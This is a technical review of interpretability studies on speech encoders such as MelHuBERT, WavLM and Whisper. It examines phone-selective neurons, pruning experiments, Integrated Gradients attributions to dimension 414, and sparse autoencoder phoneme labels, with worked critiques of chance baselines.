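Most of their experiments use MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT that needs less compute to train. In *MelHuBERT*, Lin, Lee and Tang (2022) replaced HuBERT's seven convolution layers with a 40-band spectrogram and simplified the training goal, which cut training time by 31.2%. They kept the 12 transformer blocks, with 3,072 neurons each. When they trained both models on the same 360 hours of audiobooks and put a phone recogniser on top, MelHuBERT reached a PER of 8.6% and HuBERT 8.1%. Findings about MelHuBERT's neurons therefore have a fair chance of holding for HuBERT's.

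### The feed-forward part as a memory

The case for looking at these neurons comes from research on text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the feed-forward part as a sum over its neurons (leaving out a constant):

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of $W_1$ is a pattern called a "key", and the matching row $v_i$ of $W_2$ is the "value" that the block adds when the input matches that key. Lin and colleagues study the numbers $f(x \cdot k_i)$ because each belongs to a single key, whereas the block's output mixes all 3,072 values.

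Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a text model with 16 blocks. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of text that matched each key best, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A typical input also activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a block, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. So even if the same account is right for speech, we should expect keys that match several kinds of sound and phones that use several keys. Neurons may still be a reasonable place to look, because they compare well with dictionary features in text models, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

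### The top 1% of every frame

GELU gives no clear point at which a neuron is off, so Lin and colleagues count the top 1% of a block's neurons by absolute value as active, which is about 31 of 3,072. The neurons of phone $k$ are then

$$S_k = \{\, j : p(\text{neuron } j \text{ is active} \mid \text{the frame is labelled } k) > 1\% \,\}$$

This definition guarantees that [m] will have neurons unless all 3,072 are equally active on its frames. Each frame has about 31 active neurons whatever it contains, so the average neuron is active on about 1% of the frames of any phone. The threshold is that average, so some neurons will exceed it if their activity differs at all. The same would be true of an encoder with random weights, or of frames labelled at random.

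The activity can be spread over the neurons in different ways. At most 62 neurons can be active on half or more of the [m] frames, since 62 times one half is 31, but 1,550 neurons could each be active on 2% of them. For the vowel [ah], Lin and colleagues found that some neurons were active much more often than others. $S_k$ discards these differences, because a neuron active on 2% of the frames counts the same as one active on 95%.

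The threshold is also easy to pass by chance when a phone is rare. If a recording contains 500 frames of a phone, six active frames are enough. Those six frames last 120 milliseconds and could all come from one word.

### Which phones share neurons

Lin and colleagues turn each $S_k$ into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every neuron that belongs to the phone, and call this list the phone's activation pattern. They compare the patterns using multidimensional scaling, which draws each phone as a point on a map so that phones with similar patterns lie close together.

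In the 8th layer's map, the nasals lie together, and so do the diphthongs, which are vowels whose sound changes as they are spoken, such as the one in "time". The semi-vowels [r], [y], [w] and [l] lie between the vowels and the consonants, although the researchers had labelled them as voiced consonants. The method does not favour this arrangement, because it treats the 39 phones as unrelated labels when counting.

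The map is evidence against the simplest version of a one-unit-per-phone code. If every phone had its own separate set of $n$ neurons, any two patterns would differ in exactly $2n$ places, and [m] would be no closer to [n] than to [s]. So the nasals must share neurons that most other phones don't use. It is less clear whether any of those neurons represents nasality. If one neuron responded to [m] and [n] and another to [n] and the "ng" sound, the three phones could still end up close together on the map. Frames near the boundary between two phones can also put a neuron into both phones' sets.

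To compare layers, the researchers use the silhouette score. For each phone, let $a$ be its average distance to the other phones of its class and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other class. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all phones. It approaches 1 when the classes are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. The classes are 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. All 12 layers scored well, and the 8th scored highest.

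The same procedure works for the speaker's gender and pitch if the patterns are computed separately for men and women, or for low, middle and high pitch (with boundaries at 129 and 180 Hz). The gender and pitch clusters were tight only in the first two layers and the last. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) reports a similar profile for a probe on HuBERT, which recovers pitch best from layer 1 ($R^2$ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and worst from layer 8 (about 0.69).

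Lin and colleagues also analysed the best layer of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. Phones formed clusters in all three. The only exception they note is that wav2vec 2.0 scored very low for gender and pitch. However, the probe in the 2026 study recovered pitch from the first layer of wav2vec 2.0 with an $R^2$ of 0.92, slightly better than from HuBERT. A low silhouette score can therefore mean that the information is spread over many neurons, or that it lies in neurons that rarely reach the top 1%, so a phone class that did not cluster might be represented just as well as one that did.

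Training MelHuBERT further to recognise phonemes, on 100 hours of labelled speech, made no significant difference to the phone clusters. Training it to identify speakers made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter. The phoneme result may mean that MelHuBERT, unlike the label-free networks of Räsänen and colleagues, had already organised its neurons by phone without labels. The silhouette score only measures how well vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants separate, though, so fine-tuning could have made [m] and [n] much easier to tell apart without changing the score.

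The study, like Reid's, did not include an encoder with random weights for comparison. Nasals also resemble one another in the spectrogram, so some of the clustering may not come from training.

### Group neurons and property neurons

A neuron that is active for nearly every phone belongs to nearly every $S_k$ and isn't much use for telling phones apart. Lin and colleagues remove such neurons in three steps. For each group $i$, such as the vowels, they first collect the neurons that belong to at least 80% of the group's phones and call this set $N_i$. Then they discard every neuron that also qualifies for another group, and finally they pool what is left:

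$$G_i = N_i \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} N_j, \qquad P = \bigcup_i G_i$$

$G_i$ contains the group neurons of group $i$, and $P$ contains the property neurons, here those for phones. With 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants, a neuron needs at least 12, 12 or 8 phones to qualify. Some imaginary neurons show what the rule selects:

| Phones in whose $S_k$ the neuron appears | Vowels (needs 12) | Voiced consonants (needs 12) | Unvoiced consonants (needs 8) | Result |
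| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All unvoiced consonants | 0 | 0 | 9 | group neuron for unvoiced consonants |
| All voiced sounds | 15 | 15 | 0 | discarded, qualifies twice |
| The three nasals | 0 | 3 | 0 | never qualifies |
| [m] only | 0 | 1 | 0 | never qualifies |
| 12 vowels and 11 voiced consonants | 12 | 11 | 0 | group neuron for vowels |

Under the broad grouping, a neuron that detects voicing or nasality perfectly fails the test, while one that hardly distinguishes vowels from voiced consonants passes. The grouping was used to find neurons for three large classes, and it can't determine whether MelHuBERT has units for articulatory features.

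Lin and colleagues also ran a version in which every phone is its own group. An [m] neuron must then be active on more than 1% of [m] frames and on at most 1% of the frames of each of the other 38 phones. A neuron active on 1.1% of [m] frames and 0.9% of each other phone's frames passes, but one that is active on every [m] can fail because of coarticulation, the overlap between neighbouring sounds. For example, if one [ah] in ten comes before an [m], each [ah] lasts five frames, and the neuron becomes active one frame early, it is active on 2% of [ah] frames, which is above the limit.

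In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe an inherent drawback of the method. It finds fewer neurons for properties with more classes, because each additional class is another chance for a neuron to be disqualified. They replaced the phone labels with clusters that an algorithm found in MelHuBERT's 9th layer. Three clusters roughly reproduced the division into vowels and consonants, with voiced consonants split between two of them. With 39 clusters, the same as the number of phones, few of the speaker-related neurons they were looking for remained outside the first and last layers.

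An entropy measure avoids the need for groups. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied one to a general audio model that also has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They measure how often a neuron's activation is positive for each class of sound, scale these numbers so that they add up to 1, and compute

$$H = -\sum_c \tilde{p}_c \log \tilde{p}_c$$

A low $H$ means that the neuron's activity is concentrated on a few classes. They did not test phones, but a neuron active only for [m] would score 0, one equally active for the three nasals would score 1.10, and one equally active for all 39 phones would score 3.66. Selecting neurons by low $H$ would therefore keep the nasality neuron that the 80% rule discards. It would still do badly on voicing, because a neuron equally active for all 30 voiced phones would score 3.40, close to the 3.66 of a neuron with no preference.

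### How many neurons there are

Lin and colleagues count property neurons by layer and by property, but not by phone, so their counts don't show how many of these neurons there are for [m]. The early layers have many more property neurons than the last layer. The researchers suggest that early layers need more of them because the information is harder to access there. For gender and pitch, the counts drop sharply in the middle layers, where those properties also form poor clusters.

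When the researchers pruned MelHuBERT down to the property neurons for phones, gender and pitch, about 20% of its neurons remained, or around 7,400 in total and 614 per layer. Even if all of them were phone neurons, each of the 39 phones would have fewer than 16 per layer on average. Some of the 614 are gender or pitch neurons, and some belong to more than one property. The overlap is larger between gender and pitch, as expected, since men's voices are usually lower than women's.

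An encoder can keep properties separate even when their neurons overlap. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) looked in HuBERT for subspaces (sets of directions) instead of neurons. In every layer, it found one subspace that holds nearly all the phone information and another for the speaker, and removing either did not damage the other. A single neuron can contribute to both subspaces.

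### Pruning everything except the property neurons

To test whether these property neurons matter, Lin and colleagues deleted the others, about 80% of the total, from all 12 layers at once. They then continued MelHuBERT's original training on 960 hours of speech until it stopped improving. For comparison, they pruned another copy to the same size using a standard rule from *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022). That rule removes the neurons whose key and value weights have the smallest total absolute value. Keeping the property neurons gave better results than the standard rule in phone recognition, speaker identification and pitch reconstruction.

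They also fine-tuned a MelHuBERT for phone recognition, then alternated between pruning and retraining it until about 5% of the neurons were left, roughly 154 per layer. Protecting the phone neurons helped here too.

The 2025 study repeated the comparison on MelHuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and its numbers make the benefit for phones look modest. It pruned the models either in a single step or gradually, removing 128 neurons per layer at a time and training for 25,000 steps after each removal. These are the PERs:

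| Model | Neurons left per layer | Unpruned | Pruned by weight size | Pruned with property neurons protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MelHuBERT, single step | 867 on average | 8.17% | 9.11% | 9.00% |
| MelHuBERT, gradual | 512 | 8.17% | 12.28% | 10.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, single step | 780 on average | 5.74% | 11.17% | 9.70% |
| wav2vec 2.0, gradual | 512 | 5.74% | 14.54% | 14.11% |

Protection helped in all four cases, but by very different amounts. It prevented about a third of the damage in the second row and only 5% in the last. In the first row, removing more than 70% of MelHuBERT's feed-forward neurons without regard to phones raised the PER by less than one point.

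Even the larger gains may not be reliable. Lin, Cheng and colleagues also tried seven variants of their own selection method on MelHuBERT with gradual pruning. All seven had PERs between 13.48% and 14.26%, worse than the 12.28% from pruning by weight size. Two of these variants selected few neurons to protect in most layers, so they should have given nearly the same result as pruning by weight size, yet they were about 2 points worse. Differences of 1 or 2 points can apparently arise for reasons unrelated to phone neurons. The paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the PER varies by chance.

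Their main method protected neurons for three clusters that correspond roughly to vowels and consonants, along with neurons for two groups of speakers. In single-step pruning of MelHuBERT, this raised speaker identification accuracy from 54.08% to 62.96% but left the PER unchanged at 9.11%. If neurons for broad phone classes were essential to phone recognition, protecting them should have lowered the PER.

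A likely explanation is redundancy. Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2021) found in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?* that up to 80% of the neurons in speech models were redundant for some tasks. They studied properties such as gender and dialect, but phones matter on nearly every frame of speech, so the encoder probably stores them at least as redundantly.

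Because the model was retrained, these experiments also don't show whether the original MelHuBERT needed its property neurons to recognise phones. The comparison with weight size doesn't show that property neurons help because they distinguish phones. They are, by definition, among the most strongly active neurons on some frames, and keeping such neurons may help whether or not they distinguish phones. A better control would keep equally active neurons chosen with shuffled phone labels.

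### Erasing neurons for male and female speakers

Lin and colleagues removed neurons without retraining in only one experiment, the erasure of male or female group neurons in a MelHuBERT fine-tuned to identify speakers. When they set the values $v_i$ of one group to zero, the error rate rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Erased neurons | Male speakers | Female speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
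| Male group | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female group | 4.1 | 18.58 |

The damage was ten times larger for men when the researchers erased the male neurons, and four and a half times larger for women when they erased the female neurons. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses each group of neurons to identify speakers of the corresponding gender.

No experiment in the paper erases the neurons for a single phone, such as [m], and checks whether the recogniser can still recognise [n] but not [m]. The result for gender neurons is a poor guide to what would happen, because the method selects a female group neuron only if it is active for at least 80% of the phones (32 of 39) when women produce them. Such a neuron is active throughout a recording, whereas an [m] neuron would matter for only a few frames at a time.

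More recent studies have removed class-specific neurons directly, but again for properties of whole recordings, such as emotion and musical genre. Kawamura and colleagues silenced 22 neurons that respond to both angry and happy speech, and recognition of those two emotions got worse. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. In music, silencing 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz mainly improved the recognition of country and pop, so silencing neurons doesn't always impair recognition of the classes they respond to. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, switched off neurons for single emotions in three models that take both audio and text. Recognition of the chosen emotion suffered most, and recognition of the others remained largely intact.

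Phones are harder to remove in this way. Self-attention has already mixed information between frames, so the frames around an [m] may also contain information about it. If the experimenter silences the [m] neurons in one layer, later layers could recover the phone from those frames.

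## One WavLM dimension and three articulatory features

Lin and colleagues looked for phones among the 3,072 neurons inside each feed-forward part. In *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, Sivalingam and Thayasivam (2025) instead studied the block outputs of WavLM Base, which has 12 blocks and 768 embedding dimensions. They asked how few of these dimensions a classifier needs to detect voicing, nasality and frication (the noisy airflow of [s] or [z]). They found that dimension 414 was the most important for all three features in nearly every layer.

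That would be surprising, since there is little reason to expect a speech property to line up with a single embedding dimension in a layer. But the method also ranks large dimensions higher, so dimension 414 may rank where it does because of its size.

### Earlier probes on wav2vec 2.0

The probe design comes from research on wav2vec 2.0. In *Domain-Informed Probing of wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings for Phonetic Features*, English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen (2022) averaged the frames within each TIMIT phone and trained a small network on each layer to identify the phone. When they scored the predictions by manner and place of articulation, the results were strong around layer 7 and weaker in the last layers. Probes trained on random numbers instead of wav2vec 2.0's vectors were less than 2% accurate per phone.

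TIMIT labels the closure of a stop, the nearly silent moment before the release, separately from the release. In layer 0, the input to the transformer blocks, the closures clustered together, as expected of sounds that are all close to silence. By layer 12, each closure had moved close to its own stop, so the closure of [k] was near [k]. Near-silence gives few clues to place of articulation, so the later layers probably added this information from the surrounding frames. A probe can therefore find an articulatory feature in frames where a listener would hardly hear it.

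A year later, English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings*, trained 39 yes-or-no probes, one each for voicing, frication and nasality at each of 13 layers. They trained on 175,232 phone averages and tested on 258,040 single frames. Accuracy was highest at layer 8 for voicing and nasality, and at layer 6 for frication. It fell somewhat for all three at layer 12, perhaps because the model had already been fine-tuned to output letters. The difference between layers 6 and 8 may not be important, because Choi, Yeo and colleagues found largely the same layer trends for different articulatory features when they tested directions in WavLM for *[b] = [d]*.

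The nasality and frication probes rarely responded to the same frame, doing so only 12 times in layer 9 across the 1,680 test recordings. English and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned a constraint on which features can occur together. But no phone in the training data had both labels, so two accurate probes would rarely overlap regardless of how the encoder stored the features. In *Are Articulatory Feature Overlaps Shrouded in Speech Embeddings?* (Shams, Gessinger and colleagues, 2024) and *Following the Embedding* (English, Shams and colleagues, 2024), the same group later used similar probes to examine how features spread between neighbouring phones.

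Like the probes of Ji and colleagues, these can show which layers contain a feature, but not which dimensions.

### Integrated Gradients

Sivalingam and Thayasivam trained the same set of 39 probes, each with one hidden layer of 200 nodes, on WavLM Base. They used much less of TIMIT, training on 4,018 phone averages and testing on 560 single frames. At 20 milliseconds per frame, the test set is about 11 seconds of speech. If 5% of those frames were nasal, there would be 28 of them, and each one a probe missed would lower its recall by 3.6 percentage points.

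To rank the dimensions, they used Integrated Gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that divides a network's output among its inputs:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

- $F$ is the probe, whose output is a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the frame is voiced.
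- $x$ is the frame's vector, and $x_i$ is its value in dimension $i$.
- $x'$ is the baseline, a reference vector that is meant to contain no signal.
- $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the frame.
- The fraction $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when dimension $i$ changes slightly.

The method averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the dimension's change from the baseline to the frame. The attributions of all dimensions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the frame and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

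The choice of baseline matters a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. For text they use a vector of zeros, reasoning that training tends to make the vectors of unimportant words small. Sivalingam and Thayasivam also chose zeros, but that reasoning does not apply to WavLM's layers, where even silence produces a vector that may be far from zero.

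They averaged each dimension's attribution over the test frames, with its sign, and then ranked the dimensions by the absolute value of the average.

### How many dimensions the probes need

With this ranking, the researchers kept the top $k$ dimensions, masked the others and measured the probe's F1 for increasing values of $k$. They then looked for the "elbow", the point at which additional dimensions stop helping much:

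1. Smooth the curve of F1 against $k$.
2. Draw a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last, and find the point on the curve that lies farthest from it.
3. Separately, split the curve in two wherever a pair of straight lines fits it best.
4. Of these two candidates, choose the one whose F1 is closer to that of all 768 dimensions.

F1 rose steeply over the first few dimensions and then levelled off gradually. The number of dimensions needed before it levelled off varied between layers and articulatory features. Sivalingam and Thayasivam plot the curves but do not state how many dimensions the rule selected, so they give no size for a minimal subset. They also do not make clear whether $k$ increased by 1 or by 10 at a time. If it increased by 10, the curve could not distinguish a feature that needs one dimension from one that needs ten.

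Two other aspects of the design make the curves hard to interpret. The researchers used the same 560 frames to rank the dimensions and to score the subsets, which tends to inflate the scores of the chosen subsets. They also did not compare these subsets with random ones of the same size, which might score well too if the encoder stores voicing redundantly.

Other studies do report how many dimensions are needed, though for different tasks. In *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dixit, Catania and colleagues (2024) ranked the 1,024 dimensions of WavLM Large by a different attribution method, SHAP, and looked for the smallest subset that best distinguished each emotion from neutral speech. These subsets had between 20 and 130 dimensions. Their size depended partly on the recordings used, with disgust needing 20 dimensions in one collection of acted speech and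 70 in another.

For phones, the closest comparison is an experiment by Aparin and colleagues, who found that one or two of HuBERT's embedding dimensions were enough to tell one vowel from all the others with high accuracy. How strongly this supports single-phone dimensions depends on how they balanced the classes, because with 15 equally common vowels, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time. Their ranking of dimensions is less problematic because it uses the Fisher score, which compares the gap between the two classes' averages with the spread within each class. A dimension with the same average in both classes therefore scores zero, however large its values are.

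### Dimension 414

Dimension 414 ranked first in 38 of the 39 probes and second in the other. Its average attribution was positive for voicing and negative for frication and nasality. Sivalingam and Thayasivam conclude that the dimension is central to how WavLM represents phonetic features.

To find out what dimension 414 measures, the researchers compared it with eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 acoustic measurements, and kept only rank correlations with an absolute value of at least 0.7. The correlations they name all involve formants, the vocal tract resonances that distinguish vowels. In layer 1, the dimension's value was lower in recordings where the first formant had a wide bandwidth, meaning a less sharp resonance. In layer 12, it was lower where the first two formants had a high average amplitude, and higher where those amplitudes varied more.

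The correlations use averages over whole recordings, so they cannot show that the dimension changes between an [m] and the vowel after it. Differences in speakers' voices or recording conditions could also produce these correlations. Rank correlation ignores the size of differences. If the average of dimension 414 were 90.01 in one recording, 90.02 in the next and 90.03 in a third, the correlation could still be perfect.

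The case for dimension 414 as a phonetic unit would be strongest if it measured how vowel-like a frame is. Vowels are voiced and have clear formants, while nasals and fricatives have weaker or less regular ones. A high value would therefore count towards voicing and against frication and nasality, which could explain all three signs. The dimension would then be a real phonetic unit, but it would represent a single scale on which [m] and [s] both differ from [a], rather than voicing, frication and nasality separately.

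### How a constant dimension can rank first

Dimension 414 could also get a large attribution without carrying any phonetic information. The attribution formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is $x_i$ when the baseline is zero, so a dimension that is large on every frame gets a large attribution as long as the probe gives it some weight.

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. The first is 90 on every frame, and the second is 1 on voiced frames and −1 on voiceless ones. A probe calculates the score

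$$g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 2\,x_2 - 9$$

and calls a frame voiced if the score is positive. Since $0.1 \times 90 = 9$, the first dimension only cancels the constant −9. The score is 2 for voiced frames and −2 for voiceless ones, and the second dimension makes the entire difference. For a linear score like this one, Integrated Gradients reduces to the weight times $x_i - x'_i$:

| | First dimension | Second dimension |
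| --- | --- | --- |
| Value on a voiced frame | 90 | 1 |
| Value on a voiceless frame | 90 | −1 |
| Zero baseline: attribution on a voiced frame | 9 | 2 |
| Zero baseline: attribution on a voiceless frame | 9 | −2 |
| Zero baseline: average if half the frames are voiced | 9 | 0 |
| Mean baseline (90, 0): attribution on a voiced frame | 0 | 2 |
| Mean baseline (90, 0): attribution on a voiceless frame | 0 | −2 |

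With a zero baseline, the useless dimension ranks first and the useful one gets an average of exactly zero. This happens partly because of the baseline and partly because averaging signed attributions lets the useful dimension's positive and negative contributions cancel. The actual probes are not linear, so their numbers would be less tidy, but the formula still multiplies by $x_i$.

The attribution signs that Sivalingam and Thayasivam found also fit this explanation. Averaged over the test frames, the attributions of all dimensions add up to the probe's average output minus its output for the zero vector. If a probe outputs 0.5 for the zero vector and is accurate on real frames, its attributions add up to 0.1 for voicing when 60% of the frames are voiced, and to −0.45 for nasality when 5% are nasal. A large constant dimension would probably account for much of either total, so we would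 expect its attribution to be positive for voicing, which most frames have, and negative for frication and nasality, which most frames lack.

The curves of F1 against $k$ cannot rule this out. Dimension 414 is the top dimension in 38 rankings, so every subset the researchers tested for those probes contains it, and the curves do not show how well the probes would do without it.

### Outlier dimensions in text and speech models

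Large dimensions of this kind are well known in text models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls them rogue dimensions and shows that a few of them dominate measures of similarity between vectors. Rogue dimensions often depend on whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the text, and they can obscure the linguistic information in the other dimensions.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the largest values in the language model LLaMA2-7B occur in two dimensions, 1415 and 2533. They appear only at a few tokens, such as the first, and stay nearly constant through the middle layers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting these values to zero severely damaged the models, but replacing them with their averages did little harm, so the models hardly needed the values to vary with the input.

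The best evidence from speech comes from XLSR-53, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 with 24 blocks. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) averaged each of its 1,024 dimensions over 1,000 Spanish recordings. In layer 12, the highest average was 90, the second highest was 15, and the median was 0.9. In every layer from 1 to 23, one dimension had a far higher average than the rest.

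However, that dimension was not constant. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues give its standard deviation in layer 12 as 9,116, a hundred times its average. The figures in that column would be more plausible as variances, which would make the standard deviation about 95. Even then, the dimension varies a lot between frames, so it could carry information. If the layer 1 figure is also a variance, the standard deviation there is about 7 around an average of 43, which is much closer to the constant dimension in the example.

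Most of the phonetic information seems to lie outside the large dimension. The researchers searched the 1,000 recordings for spoken words by comparing WavLM's vectors directly. Among the ten best matches, 54.7% contained the right word, against 16.8% with MFCCs, even though the large dimension makes all the vectors look alike. Similarly, *A Closer Look at Wav2Vec2 Embeddings for On-Device Single-Channel Speech Enhancement* (2024) found that wav2vec 2.0's vectors stay similar in magnitude throughout a recording and concluded that the phonetic content lies in small variations between frames.

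The evidence for WavLM is less direct. A large constant dimension makes vectors point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found it in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, and *Investigating Pre-trained Audio Encoders in the Low-Resource Condition* (2023) reports that WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 are more anisotropic than Whisper. But anisotropy can have other causes, and Sivalingam and Thayasivam do not report the average or spread of dimension 414, which would most easily show whether it is an outlier. An outlier still seems more likely to me than a phonetic unit, because the same dimension ranks first for three features in layers that otherwise represent speech quite differently.

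### Testing dimension 414 directly

The researchers could check this by repeating the ranking with the average frame as the baseline instead of zeros. A dimension that hardly varies would then get almost no attribution. They would have to average the absolute values of the attributions, because with a mean baseline the signed averages are zero for every dimension of a linear probe. If dimension 414 still ranked first, the size of its values alone could not explain its rank.

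Sivalingam and Thayasivam could run a more decisive test by training one set of probes on the 767 dimensions other than 414 and another set on dimension 414 alone. If the probes without dimension 414 did as well as the original probes, and those on dimension 414 alone did no better than guessing, the dimension would be an outlier with no phonetic role. If the probes on dimension 414 alone detected voicing well, the dimension would carry information about voicing, even if the probes without it did as well as the originals.

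When removing dimension 414 from the input to an already trained probe, the experimenter should replace it with its average rather than zero. In the two-dimension example, setting the first dimension to zero lowers the scores from 2 and −2 to −7 and −11, so the probe classifies every frame as voiceless. Its recall for voicing falls from 100% to zero, even though the dimension contained no information about voicing.

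## Dictionary features for phones in Whisper and HuBERT

Each dictionary feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a direction that can combine all 768 embedding dimensions, so phones do not have to line up with single dimensions for the SAE to capture them. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT base (12 in each), then looked for phonemes among the dictionary features. They also removed features until a classifier could no longer recognise a spoken vowel, and checked how many features reappear when training starts from different random weights.

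### What the dictionaries contain

The figure of 50 active dictionary features per frame is an average. The SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole recording instead of the 50 largest on each frame. A one-second recording has about 50 frames with 6,144 activations each, and BatchTopK keeps the top 2,500 of these roughly 307,200 activations. One frame may have 20 active features and another 80.

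The researchers also tried dictionaries four times as large, which reconstructed the layers about equally well. Reconstruction error therefore gives little reason to prefer 6,144 entries to 24,576, although the choice probably affects how many dictionary features a phone gets.

About 40% of the training frames were speech, 45% were music and 15% were other sounds, so many dictionary features may have nothing to do with phones. The reported share of Whisper's dictionary features that specialise in speech at the level of single frames peaks at about 3.5%. But this count misses phone detectors, because a dictionary feature qualifies only if it is active on a share of speech frames at least 4 percentage points higher than its share of music frames or of other sounds. If [m] makes up 3% of the speech, a perfect [m] detector is active on 3% of the speech frames and cannot qualify.

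### Phoneme labels and how they score

To label the dictionary features, the researchers aligned 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, a corpus of English audiobooks, and applied the majority rule: a dictionary feature gets a phoneme's label if that phoneme fills more than half of its active frames. They then tested the labels of each model's last layer on 1,000 LibriTTS recordings. A frame counts as correct if at least one of its active dictionary features has the right label:

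$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{\,t : \text{some } j \in A_t \text{ has the label } y_t\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, $y_t$ is the phoneme that the alignment gives for frame $t$, and $A_t$ is the set of labelled dictionary features active on that frame. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

These numbers are not directly comparable to the accuracy of a phoneme classifier, which has to choose one answer per frame. Under this rule, a frame of [m] counts as correct even if its active dictionary features have the labels [m], [n], [b] and [a]. Wrong labels are not penalized, so each additional active label makes a match more likely.

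### What random labels would score

With 40 phonemes, a classifier that guesses would be right on 2.5% of frames. The scoring rule allows far more than one guess. If $n$ active dictionary features each have a label drawn at random from 40 phonemes, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{n}$$

| Labelled dictionary features active on the frame | Chance that at least one random label is right |
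| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 92% |

With 50 active dictionary features, random labels would match on about 72% of frames. The scores of 0.92 and 0.89 are much less impressive against that baseline than against one of 2.5%.

The 72% depends on several assumptions, most importantly that all 50 active dictionary features have a label and count towards the score. Many of them probably have no label, because no single phoneme fills most of their active frames. Aparin and colleagues also count a feature as active only above a threshold, which further reduces the number that count towards the score. They report neither the threshold for this test nor how many features received labels. If only ten labelled features were active on a typical frame, random labels would score 22%.

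The other assumptions matter less. The calculation assumes that every frame has exactly 50 active dictionary features. If half the frames had 20 and half had 80, the average would fall to 63%. The calculation also assumes that all labels are equally likely. If ten common phonemes made up half of the speech and thirty rarer ones the other half, and the labels followed the same distribution, random labels would score about 75%.

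So the true chance level could be much lower than 72%. Shuffling the labels among the labelled dictionary features and rescoring the same recordings with the same threshold would measure it. This would preserve the number of active labels on every frame and the number of dictionary features per phoneme, but break the connection between the labels and the sounds.

The real labels are certainly better than random ones on the recordings used for labelling, because the majority rule requires each label to be right on more than half of the frames where its dictionary feature is active. But labels that barely meet this requirement could still score highly together. If four labelled dictionary features were active on every frame and each was right half the time, independently of the others, the score would be 94%. With three it would be 88%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since many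 will fall on the same boundary frames, but scores around 0.9 do not require any one dictionary feature to identify a phoneme reliably. Whisper's slightly higher score could also just mean that more of its labelled dictionary features are active at once.

Aparin and colleagues do not make clear whether they used the same 1,000 recordings for labelling and testing. If they did, a dictionary feature active on only three frames, all from a single [m], would get the label [m] and then be right every time in testing.

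### Phonemes, parts of phonemes and classes

The majority rule also favours phonemes over articulatory classes. Suppose [n], the most common nasal in English, fills 60% of the nasal frames in the recordings. A dictionary feature that detects nasality perfectly then gets the label [n] and counts as correct on every [n] frame, which looks like evidence for a phoneme unit. A voicing detector would get no label, because no single phoneme fills half of all voiced speech. The experiment therefore can't distinguish phone units from articulatory ones, and it would miss the broadest articulatory units.

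Other dictionary features are narrower than a phoneme. The researchers picked 1,000 features at random from each model, among those active at least once a second on average, and compared them with electrical signals recorded from the scalps of 19 people listening to an audiobook. About 1.5% of HuBERT's and 1% of Whisper's correlated significantly with the signal at an electrode towards the back of the head. Many of these were active mostly on a particular vowel, but not every time it occurred. They may represent that vowel in certain contexts or voices, in which case the dictionary divides one vowel among several features.

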